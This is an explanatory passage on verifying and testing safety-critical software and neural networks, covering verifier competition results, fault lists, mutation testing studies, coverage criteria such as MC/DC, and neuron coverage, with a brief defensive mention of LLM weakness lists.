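When developers retrain a network, a computer can repeat the proof, which is another advantage over relying on failure-free hours. Finding all the instructions that the VerticalCAS networks might give took 5.5 hours of processor time.

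### How large a network today's verifiers can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in Lisbon. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the 2025 main track, or 95%. It found proofs for 1,493 and counterexamples for 1,082. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six sets of problems, the last two from a separate track.

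| Problem set | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advises turns | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifies pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifies pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| ViT | Classifies pictures | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
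| VGGNet16 | Classifies pictures | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Three verifiers solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds each. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so that result is less impressive than it looks. The ViT networks are small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, and they were harder to verify than their size suggests. These percentages don't show how often verification would work in practice, because the α,β-CROWN team supplied the TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and ViT problems itself, after removing many easy ones.

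Verifiers also make mistakes. The α,β-CROWN team also supplied a set of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, and its verifier found all 50. Two other verifiers wrongly reported 12 and 18 of these false properties as proved. Rounding makes such errors hard to judge, because a counterexample found on one computer sometimes failed on another. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) adds that ONNX, the standard file format for the networks, has no formal definition of what its operations mean. Kaulen and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

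### Pictures and sentences

Collision avoidance suits formal verification because its inputs are a few physical quantities. Engineers can describe the dangerous region exactly because "less than 2,000 ft away and directly ahead" translates easily into limits on distance and angle. For the bus's camera, they would need a formula that identifies exactly which sets of 150,528 numbers show a pedestrian. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that a network would probably be unnecessary if someone could fully specify what it should do.

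Researchers therefore settle for narrower properties. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes that most work has concentrated on local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input don't change the network's answer. A proof of local robustness might cover every picture within one brightness step of a photograph, a huge number of pictures that all look the same to a person. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, the new picture is outside that region. Proofs around 10,000 test photographs therefore cover very little of the bus's domain, and testers still have to check whether those photographs include a pedestrian on a rainy night.

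Some VNN-COMP problems are meant to describe more useful regions. In one set, a second network generates pictures of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier then has only five inputs, and three verifiers solved all 21 problems. The proofs cover every picture the generator can produce from those inputs, but someone still has to show that real scenes look like the generated ones.

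Another set of 100 problems models how a picture changes when the camera moves. The best verifiers solved 99 of them, but in a typical problem the camera moves by at most a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction, so covering one metre of movement would take 50,000 such proofs.

For sentences, the safeNLP set starts with messages such as medical questions. Its creators reworded each message in several ways, used a language model to convert every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains all the versions. The verifier must prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647.

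Either result is hard to interpret for real messages. A customer may word a message so that it falls outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The box around "I did not receive the parcel" might even include "I did receive the parcel". The proof also assumes that messages are converted into numbers correctly.

The shop can get a more useful guarantee by proving that the refund tool enforces its €2,000 daily cap, although the proof wouldn't show that the right customers get refunds.

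### The objection that a specification can be incomplete

A proof covers only the requirements in its specification. If the specification includes the bus's 40 m rule for braking at night, a proof attempt would fail and expose the programmer's omission, which none of the three coverage scores revealed. If the specification's writer also forgot the rule, the proof would succeed even though the bus would still brake late.

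A specification can also require the wrong behaviour. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks they checked. Engineers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks favour their previous advice. The seL4 project likewise warns that users may expect behaviour that its proofs don't cover.

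A verifier checks only the property it is given. A test oracle also depends on a specification, but a person who watches the bus brake late on a dark road may notice a problem that no rule mentions. Engineers therefore still need to test a verified system on real roads.

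## Fault lists tried out on circuits, programs and trained models

The bus's developers also want to know which mistakes their tests would expose, and they can measure this with a fault list. Chip makers have used fault lists for decades to check whether each chip matches its design, and the method works best for circuits.

### Six faults in one gate

Digital circuits consist of gates, which combine bits. An AND gate has two inputs, A and B, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. In the stuck-at model, a defect leaves one connection permanently at 0 or at 1. The gate has three connections, so it has six stuck-at faults. The table shows what the faulty gate outputs in three tests, with detected faults in bold.

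| Fault | A = 1, B = 1 (correct: 1) | A = 0, B = 1 (correct: 0) | A = 1, B = 0 (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stuck at 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| A stuck at 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| B stuck at 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| B stuck at 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Output stuck at 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Output stuck at 1 | 1 | **1** | **1** |

The inputs 11, 01 and 10 detect all six faults, so fault coverage is 100%. The input 00 is unnecessary under this model. A gate that was wrong only for 00 would pass all three tests, but no single stuck connection can cause that error.

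The saving is much larger in bigger circuits. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers and a carry bit has 2¹²⁹ possible inputs, or about 7 × 10³⁸. A simple design uses 320 two-input gates, each with six stuck-at faults, for a total of 1,920. Eight tests detect them all, because the circuit repeats the same five-gate stage 64 times and the tests can give every stage all eight combinations of its three input bits. A wrong sum bit appears directly in the result, and a wrong carry bit changes the next sum bit.

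Engineers rarely work out such tests by hand. Automatic test-pattern generation is software that finds a test for each fault on the list. Suppose a circuit calculates (A AND B) OR C, and the output of the AND gate is stuck at 0. The software proceeds as follows:

1. Activate the fault by giving the stuck connection the opposite value. This requires A = 1 and B = 1.
2. Carry the difference to an output. This requires C = 0, because the OR gate outputs 1 whenever C is 1.
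3. Check that the circuit's inputs can supply all these values at once. Here they can, and the test is 110.
4. Simulate the test on the other listed faults and cross off any that it also detects.

A few faults never change the output, so no test can detect them. For example, the circuit (A AND B) OR A always outputs A, even if its AND gate is stuck at 0. Engineers usually leave such faults out when they calculate coverage.

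### What the stuck-at model misses

Real defects don't always hold a connection at one value. Two neighbouring wires may touch, which matters only when they should carry different values. A slow gate may produce the right value too late, which a test at low speed will miss. A broken transistor may leave a gate's output at its previous value, which only shows up when two tests run in the right order. Stuck-at tests catch many of these defects by chance, and chip makers also use other fault lists for short circuits and delays.

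None of these lists includes mistakes in the design. If a designer uses an OR gate where the specification needs an AND gate, the test software treats the OR gate's output as correct, so every chip will pass with the same mistake. This matters for software, where nearly all faults are design faults.

### Weighting failures by how often they occur

Car makers also use fault lists for sensors, wires and other hardware. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and how each failure would affect the vehicle. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, combines this analysis with a rating of each hazard. As RoboticLab explains, engineers rate a hazard such as unintended braking by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and whether the driver could control it. The rating determines a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest.

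The standard also calls for diagnostic coverage, the share of a part's failure rate that built-in checks detect or control. The table shows invented failure rates for the bus's brake-pedal sensor.

| Failure | Failures per billion hours | Caught by a range check | Caught with a second sensor as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wire | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Short circuit | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Reading drifts within the normal range | 20 | 0 | 19 |
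| Total | 100 | 80 (80%) | 99 (99%) |

A range check catches only two of the three kinds of failure, but those two are the most frequent, so its diagnostic coverage is 80%. ISO 26262 sets a related target for the safety-related hardware as a whole. At level B, no more than 10% of the failure rate must still be able to cause the hazard directly with the checks in place. The limit is 3% at level C and 1% at D.

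### Two objections to fault lists for software

Khlaaf argues that techniques such as failure mode and effects analysis don't suit software or AI because they were designed for random failures. Engineers can measure how often a wire breaks, but nobody has a rate for how often programmers type 20 instead of 40. Her example of a systematic failure is two parts of a program wrongly accessing a shared variable at the same time, much like the shop's double refund. She adds that listing how each part can fail leaves out failures that emerge from the whole system. The double refund is one of these, since each request would have worked correctly by itself.

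This is a good argument against calculating diagnostic coverage for a program, since there are no failure rates to put in the table, but it doesn't rule out fault lists. Stuck-at coverage is the share of listed faults that the tests would detect if those faults were present. It uses no failure rates, and testers can calculate the same share for typing mistakes.

RoboticLab objects more broadly that fault lists are "antithetical" to the validation of decision-based systems, and Razdan and colleagues agree. Software testers worry most about "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody anticipated and so nobody can list. RoboticLab describes randomly generated tests as a key technique for finding them.

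But a fault list would still be useful if tests that detect the listed faults also detected unlisted ones. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed in 1978 that programs generally show what they called the coupling effect, in which tests sensitive enough to detect all simple mistakes also detect complex ones.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing is based on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests that detect small faults also detect most complex ones. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, and puts one small fault in each. It might change a "less than" sign, replace a number or delete a statement. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

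*Lecture 2*, from a software engineering course, uses a routine that returns the smaller of two numbers. If a < b it returns a, and otherwise it returns b. The table shows what three mutants return.

| Mutant | Test with a = 1, b = 2 | Test with a = 2, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses > in place of < | 2 (killed) | 2 (killed) |
| Always returns b | 2 (killed) | 1 |
| Uses ≤ in place of < | 1 | 1 |

No test can kill the third mutant, because it differs from the original only when a and b are equal, and then both programs give the same answer. Like the untestable fault in the AND gate, such an equivalent mutant should not count. But no algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so people have to look for them by hand.

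Without the equivalent mutant, the first test alone scores 100%, but a routine that always returned `a` would also pass that test. The tester would notice this gap only if the tool also produced that routine as a mutant, so a mutation score depends on which changes the tool makes.

### Why running the faulty line isn't enough

In 1992 the software researcher Jeffrey Voas described three conditions for a test to reveal a fault:

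- **Execution:** the test runs the faulty code.
- **Infection:** the fault makes some of the program's internal data wrong.
- **Propagation:** the wrong data change the output.

In the bus example, the rain threshold is mistyped as 20 m instead of 40 m. A test in rain with an obstacle at 10 m executes the faulty line and gives the threshold the wrong value. The bus brakes anyway, so the error doesn't propagate. It propagates only if the obstacle is at least 20 m but less than 40 m away.

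Tests at other distances miss the fault that makes the bus brake at exactly 20 m on a dry road because they fail a different condition. Every dry-road test executes the comparison, but it gives a wrong answer only at 20 m, so the fault never infects the data in the other tests.

Testers can multiply the probabilities of the three conditions to get the chance that a test detects a fault. If 10% of random tests have rain, and a quarter of those have an obstacle at the distance that matters, one test has a 0.1 × 1 × 0.25 = 2.5% chance of detecting the mistyped threshold. Branch coverage measures only execution, but a test counts towards the mutation score only if it meets all three conditions, just as a circuit test has to activate a fault and carry the difference to an output.

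### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 real faults in five Java programs with 321,000 lines of code. For each fault they had the faulty program, the repaired program and a test that a developer had added to expose the fault. They made mutants of the repaired program and counted the fault as coupled to a mutant if the added test killed one that the other tests had missed.

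| Result | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled to a mutant | 262 (73%) | Wrong comparison in a condition |
| Would need a stronger version of an existing change | 25 | Two arguments in the wrong order |
| Would need a new kind of change | 7 | Missing call that makes text safe for a web page |
| No suitable change exists | 63 | Wrong algorithm |

Some of these results come from tests reaching new code. Of the 258 added tests that reached no new statements, only 59% killed additional mutants.

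To fix 37 of the 63 faults in the last row, programmers had to change or replace the algorithm. Four were numerical errors. In one of these, a program checked whether u or v was zero by checking whether u × v was zero. Both were whole numbers, and Java keeps only the last 32 binary digits of such a product. For example, 65,536 × 65,536 is 2³², whose last 32 binary digits are all zeros, so the program gets zero even though neither number is zero. The hazards of "not a number" also belong to the group of numerical errors.

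The method favours mutants in one respect, because Just and colleagues mutated the repaired programs, while a developer has only the faulty one. If the programmer forgot the bus's rule for braking at night, a tool can imitate the fault by deleting that rule from the repaired program, but the faulty program has no such rule to delete.

Fraser and Just (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, partly answer this concern. They analysed almost 15 million mutants and a set of past fixes for high-priority faults. They conclude that mutation testing of the changes that introduced those faults would have reported a mutant that no test killed. Writing a test to kill that mutant could have prevented the fault.

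A stricter definition of coupling gives a lower figure. In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad made 32,002 mutants of the lines that developers had changed to fix 144 real faults. They called a mutant strongly coupled if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault did, for the same reasons. Only 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled, and 51% of the faults had at least one such mutant.

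One kind of change, which replaces the value a routine returns, produced 18,679 of the 32,002 mutants, or 58%. A mutation score for the whole set would therefore mostly measure how well the tests detect wrong return values. Gay and Salahirad calculate that keeping only the kinds of change with the best record of coupling would cut the number of mutants by 81%.

### The effect of larger test sets

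A set of 1,000 tests usually kills more mutants and finds more faults than a set of ten, so mutation score and fault detection can rise together even if mutants have little to do with real faults. When Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) controlled for test set size in nine C and Java programs, in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, the correlation between the two became weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so the rest mostly added noise to the score.

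The test sets with the highest mutation scores found significantly more faults than random test sets of the same size. Testers can therefore use surviving mutants as suggestions for further tests, but a rise in mutation score from 70% to 80% doesn't necessarily mean a similar rise in the share of faults found.

Hand-written fault lists may behave differently from mutants. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while faults planted by people seemed harder to detect. The study's 38 real faults all came from one program. A later study of the same program by Akbar Siami Namin and Sahitya Kakarla found only a weak correlation between killing mutants and finding faults.

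Tests for simple artificial faults also expose many real faults that nobody put on a list, so "antithetical" is too strong for programs. But these studies provide little evidence about unknown unknowns, because they included only faults that somebody had found. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 apparent bug fixes and kept only the 357 faults they could reproduce and isolate. Faults that depend on timing, such as the double refund, are hard to reproduce and so less likely to be in the sample.

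### Faults in how developers build a network

The program that trains a neural network may contain mistakes, even though the trained network itself has no line of code with a mistyped threshold. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova and colleagues classified such mistakes. They analysed 1,059 online posts and reported issues, interviewed 20 developers, and then surveyed another 21 to check the result, according to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024). The taxonomy has 92 types of fault, including wrong labels in the training data and an unsuitable loss function, which is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

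These 92 types could serve as the denominator of a coverage score, but they are very broad. For example, "wrong labels" is a single type, even though developers can mislabel any of 10,000 training pictures. The taxonomy also lists only faults made in building a network, not every error the finished network may make. A developer can avoid all 92 and still produce a network that misses pedestrians on rainy nights, because the training data had too few examples of them in those conditions or the task was too difficult.

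Tools for making mutant networks either change the training data or training program and then train a new network, or change a network that is already trained. DeepMutation, which Lei Ma and colleagues published in 2018, proposed both approaches, such as duplicating training data before training or blocking a neuron afterwards. DeepCrime, which Humbatova and colleagues published in 2021, makes its changes before training. They based its 35 kinds of change on studies of real faults and implemented 24, such as removing part of the training data or lowering the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the network).

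### When a mutant network counts as killed

Training usually involves chance, because the network's weights start at random values and the examples come in random order. If developers train the same program twice, they get two networks that make different mistakes, so a mutant network may do worse than the original even if the deliberate fault had no effect.

Suppose developers train the original program five times, and the networks correctly classify 95%, 94%, 96%, 95% and 94% of the test pictures. They then mislabel some of the training data and train five mutants, which score 93%, 95%, 94%, 92% and 93%. The mutants average 93.4%, compared with 94.8% for the originals. But the second mutant scores higher than the second original, so a developer who compared only that pair would conclude that the fault was harmless.

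A standard statistical test, the t-test, gives about a 6% chance of a difference at least this large if the fault had no effect. Many researchers require less than 5%, and by that rule the mutant survives. With ten networks of each kind and the same averages and spread, the probability would be about 0.6%, and the same test pictures would kill the mutant. A mutation score for networks therefore depends on how many times developers repeat the training, as well as on the tests.

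Developers can also estimate the probability that a single picture kills a mutant. They pair each original network with one mutant and count the pairs in which the original gets the picture right and the mutant gets it wrong. If this happens in three of five pairs, the picture's killing probability is 60%. Here too, a picture can kill a mutant by chance, even if the mutant's fault has no effect. If any newly trained network has a 10% chance of getting the picture wrong, the killing probability for such a mutant is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% on average.

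### How closely mutant networks resemble real faults

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) were the first to compare both kinds of mutant with real faults, in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*. They collected 86 real faults, each with a repaired version, and trained every version five times. They compared how likely each test input, such as a picture, was to kill each mutant with how likely it was to kill the real fault. The table shows how their two measures are calculated, using invented numbers for three pictures.

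| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Real fault | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Larger of the two | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Coupling strength is the sum of the smaller values divided by the mutant's total, or 1.0 / 1.2 = 0.83. It is high when the tests that kill the mutant also expose the real fault. Similarity is lower, at 1.0 / 2.2 = 0.45, because picture 3 always exposes the real fault but never kills the mutant.

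Ahmed and colleagues used DeepCrime to make changes before training and DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation, to make changes afterwards. For most of DeepCrime's changes, the median coupling strength was above 0.5, and the highest was about 0.6, but similarity was only about 0.15 to 0.25. DeepMutation++ did worse on both measures, by a statistically significant margin. Both tools did worse on faults in training data than on faults in training programs.

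Part of DeepCrime's advantage may come from chance. Its mutants and the networks with real faults are all newly trained, so both will sometimes fail on difficult pictures that the original got right. DeepMutation++ alters the original network directly, so its mutants lack this variation. Ahmed and colleagues point out that low killing probabilities carry little weight, but their combined effect over many difficult pictures could still matter. Developers could estimate this effect by retraining the correct program and treating the result as a mutant.

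Training the mutants is slow. DeepCrime produced a median of 153 mutants per fault, so training each one five times takes 765 trainings. At an hour per training, one computer would need 32 days. Ahmed and colleagues report that MuFF, a 2025 tool that alters trained networks, produces mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime. MuFF is slightly less sensitive to the quality of the test data, and its developers didn't examine whether its mutants resemble real mistakes.

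### Stop signs, railway tracks and missing fog

Testers can also list conditions that are likely to cause trouble and look for pictures of them. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, describe a process with four steps:

1. Choose a class of defect, such as missing weather conditions or sensitivity to noise, and a way to measure it.
2. Measure the test data and add pictures if the result is below the target.
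3. Run the network on the new pictures. If it does worse than before, the pictures have exposed a weakness.
4. Repeat with another class of defect.

One test of this used a network that recognises stop signs. The network missed 3.3% of the signs in the original test data, but 32.6% after artificial snow was added to the pictures. With noise designed to fool it, the network mistook 25.8% of the altered pictures for stop signs.

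Their second network identified railway tracks. They labelled its test pictures by weather, objects and surroundings, and the pictures included 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, a two-way coverage of 99.7%. But fog wasn't among the labels. When they added artificial fog to the pictures, the network's score for marking the right areas fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

The fog example supports RoboticLab's objection, because the score was nearly perfect even though nobody had listed fog, a common weather condition. It also shows how developers can improve a list, by adding the missing condition and testing it from then on.

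Step 3 counts any picture that makes the network fail as a good test, even if a camera could never take it. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that testers should check whether artificial defects can occur in the ODD. Their new pictures were all artificial, and they didn't compare the process with collecting more pictures at random. The experiments therefore show that the two networks have weaknesses, but not that this process is the best way to find them.

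### Weakness lists for language models

The online shop could start from a published list of weaknesses, such as the *Top 10 for LLM Applications* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The 2025 edition includes prompt injection (text that makes a model ignore its instructions), disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (more power to act than the task needs) and misinformation.

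If coverage is measured against the ten entries, ten tests can reach 100%, but that would mean very little because an entry like "prompt injection" includes every message that might mislead the model. Passing one test shows only that one of those messages didn't. "A stuck at 0", by contrast, describes one exact fault, which a test either detects or doesn't.

To get a useful denominator, the shop has to turn each entry into a list of specific items in its own system.

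| Weakness | What the shop can list | What it can't list |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | Each limit in the refund tool | Harmful combinations of permitted actions |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Each type of data the tools can return | Every way to ask for it |
| Prompt injection | Each source of text the model reads, such as chats and order notes | Every wording of an attack |
| Misinformation | Each rule in the model's instructions | Every false statement the model might invent |

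The first row works much like ordinary mutation testing. Suppose the refund tool limits four things: the refund amount, the age of the order, the number of refunds per chat (one) and the daily total (€2,000). The shop makes four copies of the tool, removes a different limit from each and runs its tests. If the tests never request more than 40 refunds of €50 in a day, they will still pass on the copy without the daily limit. The score is then at most 75%, and the shop knows to add a test that exceeds that limit.

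The shop can do the same with the model's instructions, but the results will vary from run to run. Suppose one rule forbids the model to promise a delivery date. In 200 test chats, the model makes such a promise 4 times with the rule and 9 times without it. This difference could easily be due to chance. At the same rates over 2,000 chats, the counts would be 40 and 90, and the shop could be confident that its tests detect the missing rule. The 40 promises made with the rule in place would be failures of the unmodified system, and the shop would need to fix them whatever the mutation score.

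## Experiments on whether coverage scores predict fault detection

Structural coverage takes much less work to measure than a mutation score, because a tool records which parts of a program the tests run and nobody has to write a fault list. Tests can't expose a mistake in a line they never run, so a low score reveals a gap. A high score is harder to interpret, and researchers disagree about whether tests with higher coverage find more faults.

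### Three ways to cover one decision

Suppose the driverless bus also has an attendant, and only one line of code can unlock the doors. The line runs if the bus has stopped and either the attendant presses a button or someone pulls the emergency release.

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. In this example, one test in which the doors unlock runs every statement. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the decision goes the other way and the doors stay locked.

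Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests that isolate the effect of each condition. In its strictest form, each condition needs two tests that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. Four tests are enough for this decision:

| Test | Bus has stopped | Button pressed | Release pulled | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Unlock |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay locked |
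| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay locked |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Unlock |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate the stopping condition, tests 1 and 3 the button, and tests 3 and 4 the release. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 such tests, whereas trying every combination takes 1,024.

Tests 1 and 2 alone give 100% statement and branch coverage, but they would not reveal that the programmer forgot the emergency release, whereas Test 4 would.

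If the programmer leaves out the brackets around "button or release", most programming languages will group "and" before "or", and the doors will unlock whenever someone pulls the release, even at 60 km/h. All four tests will still pass, with 100% MC/DC. If the tester replaces test 2 with one in which the bus is moving and someone pulls only the release, the tests still isolate every condition of the intended decision, and the new test exposes the mistake. Two test sets can therefore both meet the strictest of these criteria while only one catches a dangerous fault.

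DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities use for airborne software, sets stricter coverage requirements for software whose failure would be more serious. It requires MC/DC for the most critical software (level A), branch coverage for level B and statement coverage for level C. Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure coverage to find code the tests missed. A gap may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code serves no purpose.

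### 31,000 test sets for five programs

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs, each with between 628 and 7,947 developer-written tests. They drew 1,000 random test sets of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on). They measured each set's statement coverage, branch coverage and modified condition coverage, a close relative of MC/DC. They used mutants in place of real faults.

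They also measured effectiveness in two ways. The first is the share of all mutants that a test set kills. The second counts only the mutants whose altered line the set runs, and measures how thoroughly the tests check the code they reach.

They compared coverage with effectiveness using Kendall's τ, which is based on every pair of test sets. It is 1 if the set with higher coverage is more effective in every pair, 0 if it is more effective in half of them, and −1 if it is more effective in none. A τ of 0.8 means that the set with higher coverage is more effective in 90% of pairs. The table shows τ for statement coverage when test sets of all sizes are mixed.

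| Program | Lines of code | τ with share of all mutants killed | τ with share of reached mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 284,000 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure Compiler | 724,000 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 178,000 | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 126,000 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 80,000 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

HSQLDB has a negative value because its high-coverage sets include tests that run a lot of code but kill few of the mutants in it.

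When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only test sets of the same size, every correlation between coverage and mutants killed fell. For Joda Time, it fell to roughly zero. For Apache POI, the correlation with the share of all mutants killed fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. In general, coverage still correlated moderately (0.4 to 0.7) with the share of all mutants killed, but only weakly with the share killed among the mutants the tests reached. Much of the original correlation arose because larger test sets both run more code and kill more mutants.

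The type of coverage made little difference, since the three scores ranked the test sets in almost the same order (τ above 0.9 for each pair). Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that developers should use coverage to find untested code but not as a target. They also suggested that the MC/DC requirement in DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, may raise costs without improving quality.

Inozemtseva and Holmes's data don't support the point about aviation very well. Aviation developers have to reach 100% modified condition coverage, but even the complete test sets reached only 9% to 70%, and the random selections from them rarely scored high. Some earlier studies found that coverage mattered only near the top of the scale, and Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that they could have missed such an effect. They reply that an effect that appears only above 90% is useless to most developers, but this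 doesn't apply to developers of flight software.

### The dispute about test set size

Some readers took the result to mean that counting tests is nearly as good as measuring coverage. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite* (2015), by a researcher in mutation testing, responds to online discussions of this kind.

At the same conference in 2014, Rahul Gopinath and colleagues presented *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, which seemed to contradict Inozemtseva and Holmes. Gopinath and colleagues point out that developers rarely compare many test sets for one program and usually want to know whether the one set they have is good enough. The study therefore compared some 250 Java projects, using each project's own tests. Statement coverage predicted the share of mutants killed better than block, branch or path coverage did. Adding the number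 of tests didn't improve the prediction, although Inozemtseva and Holmes objected that this may be because coverage rises with the number of tests.

Holmes and Gopinath later worked together on a paper about the contradiction, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They and their coauthors argue that researchers shouldn't hold test set size fixed in this way. Developers write tests to check a new feature or to reach code that no test has run, and the number of tests follows from those goals. The number is also arbitrary, because one long test can replace ten short ones. Since coverage and size are closely linked, holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection.

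Chen and colleagues also found a statistical problem in studies that check whether test sets detect one particular real fault. For example, 23 of 6,068 available tests detect one fault in the Closure Compiler. A random tenth of the tests will include at least one of those 23 with a probability of about 1 − 0.9²³ = 91%. Because nearly every test set of that size finds the fault, even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only 0.56, which a reader might call moderate. For 15% of the 231 faults they examined, the maximum possible correlation at this size was below 0.1.

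This weakens the finding by Papadakis and colleagues that, among test sets of the same size, mutation scores correlate only weakly with real fault detection. It matters less for the 2014 experiment, which measured the share of thousands of mutants killed rather than whether a single fault was detected. The more general objection applies to both. Developers want to know whether tests chosen to raise coverage find more faults than the same number of tests chosen at random, and a correlation among randomly chosen sets doesn't answer that.

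### Neuron coverage

A neural network runs almost all its code on every input, so one picture can give 100% statement coverage. Neuron coverage instead counts the neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test. For a test set T and a network with a set of neurons N,

coverage = |{n in N : output of n on x > t for some x in T}| / |N|.

The small braking network from the discussion of proof has two neurons. For speed x and closeness y, unit 1 outputs ReLU(x + y) and unit 2 outputs ReLU(x − y). A test with x = 0.5 and y = 0.3 gives outputs of 0.8 and 0.2. This one test covers both neurons (100%) if the threshold is 0, but only unit 1 (50%) if the threshold is 0.5.

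The 100% neuron coverage is little evidence that the network is safe. Suppose training had produced the score 0.3 + unit 1 − 2 × unit 2, which multiplies unit 2 by 2 instead of by 1 as in the safe network. On the test input, the score is 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.7, so the bus brakes and the test passes. At x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, the score is 0.3 + 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.3, and the bus doesn't brake. The test also leaves out every case in which unit 2 is off, but this doesn't reduce the coverage because neuron coverage counts only neurons that switch on.

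Coverage scores also depend on the type of neuron, so two equally accurate networks can get very different scores from the same tests. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, compares neurons whose output is always positive with neurons whose output ranges from −1 to 1. At a threshold of 0, a single input covers all the neurons of the first type but not all of the second.

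Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with a tool called DeepXplore. It alters an input until several networks trained for the same task disagree, which means at least one of them is wrong. At the same time, it tries to activate new neurons. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in networks trained on five datasets, including cases in which a self-driving car would have hit a guard rail. But because the tool sought disagreement and coverage together, these results don't show how much coverage contributed to finding the errors.

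In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether increasing neuron coverage produces better test sets. They added a reward for activating more varied neurons to existing methods of attacking networks. Test sets with higher neuron coverage found fewer errors, contained inputs that looked less natural and led to a less balanced mix of answers.

### Newer scores for networks

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists new neuron-based criteria for nearly every year from 2017 to 2024. K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's output range from training into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs above or below that range. Other criteria count combinations of neurons, but this quickly becomes impractical because a layer of 4,096 neurons has 8.4 million pairs and 11 billion triples.

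NeuraL Coverage (NLC), published in 2023, measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, without using a threshold or dividing the outputs into sections. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests make a neuron output 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

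NLC's developers had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. It rises from 25 to 62.5 if the tests with 5 and −5 come first, but stays at 100 if those with 10 and −10 do. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test pictures 20 times, and for one network the lowest score was 10.4% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the score barely reflects the other layers.

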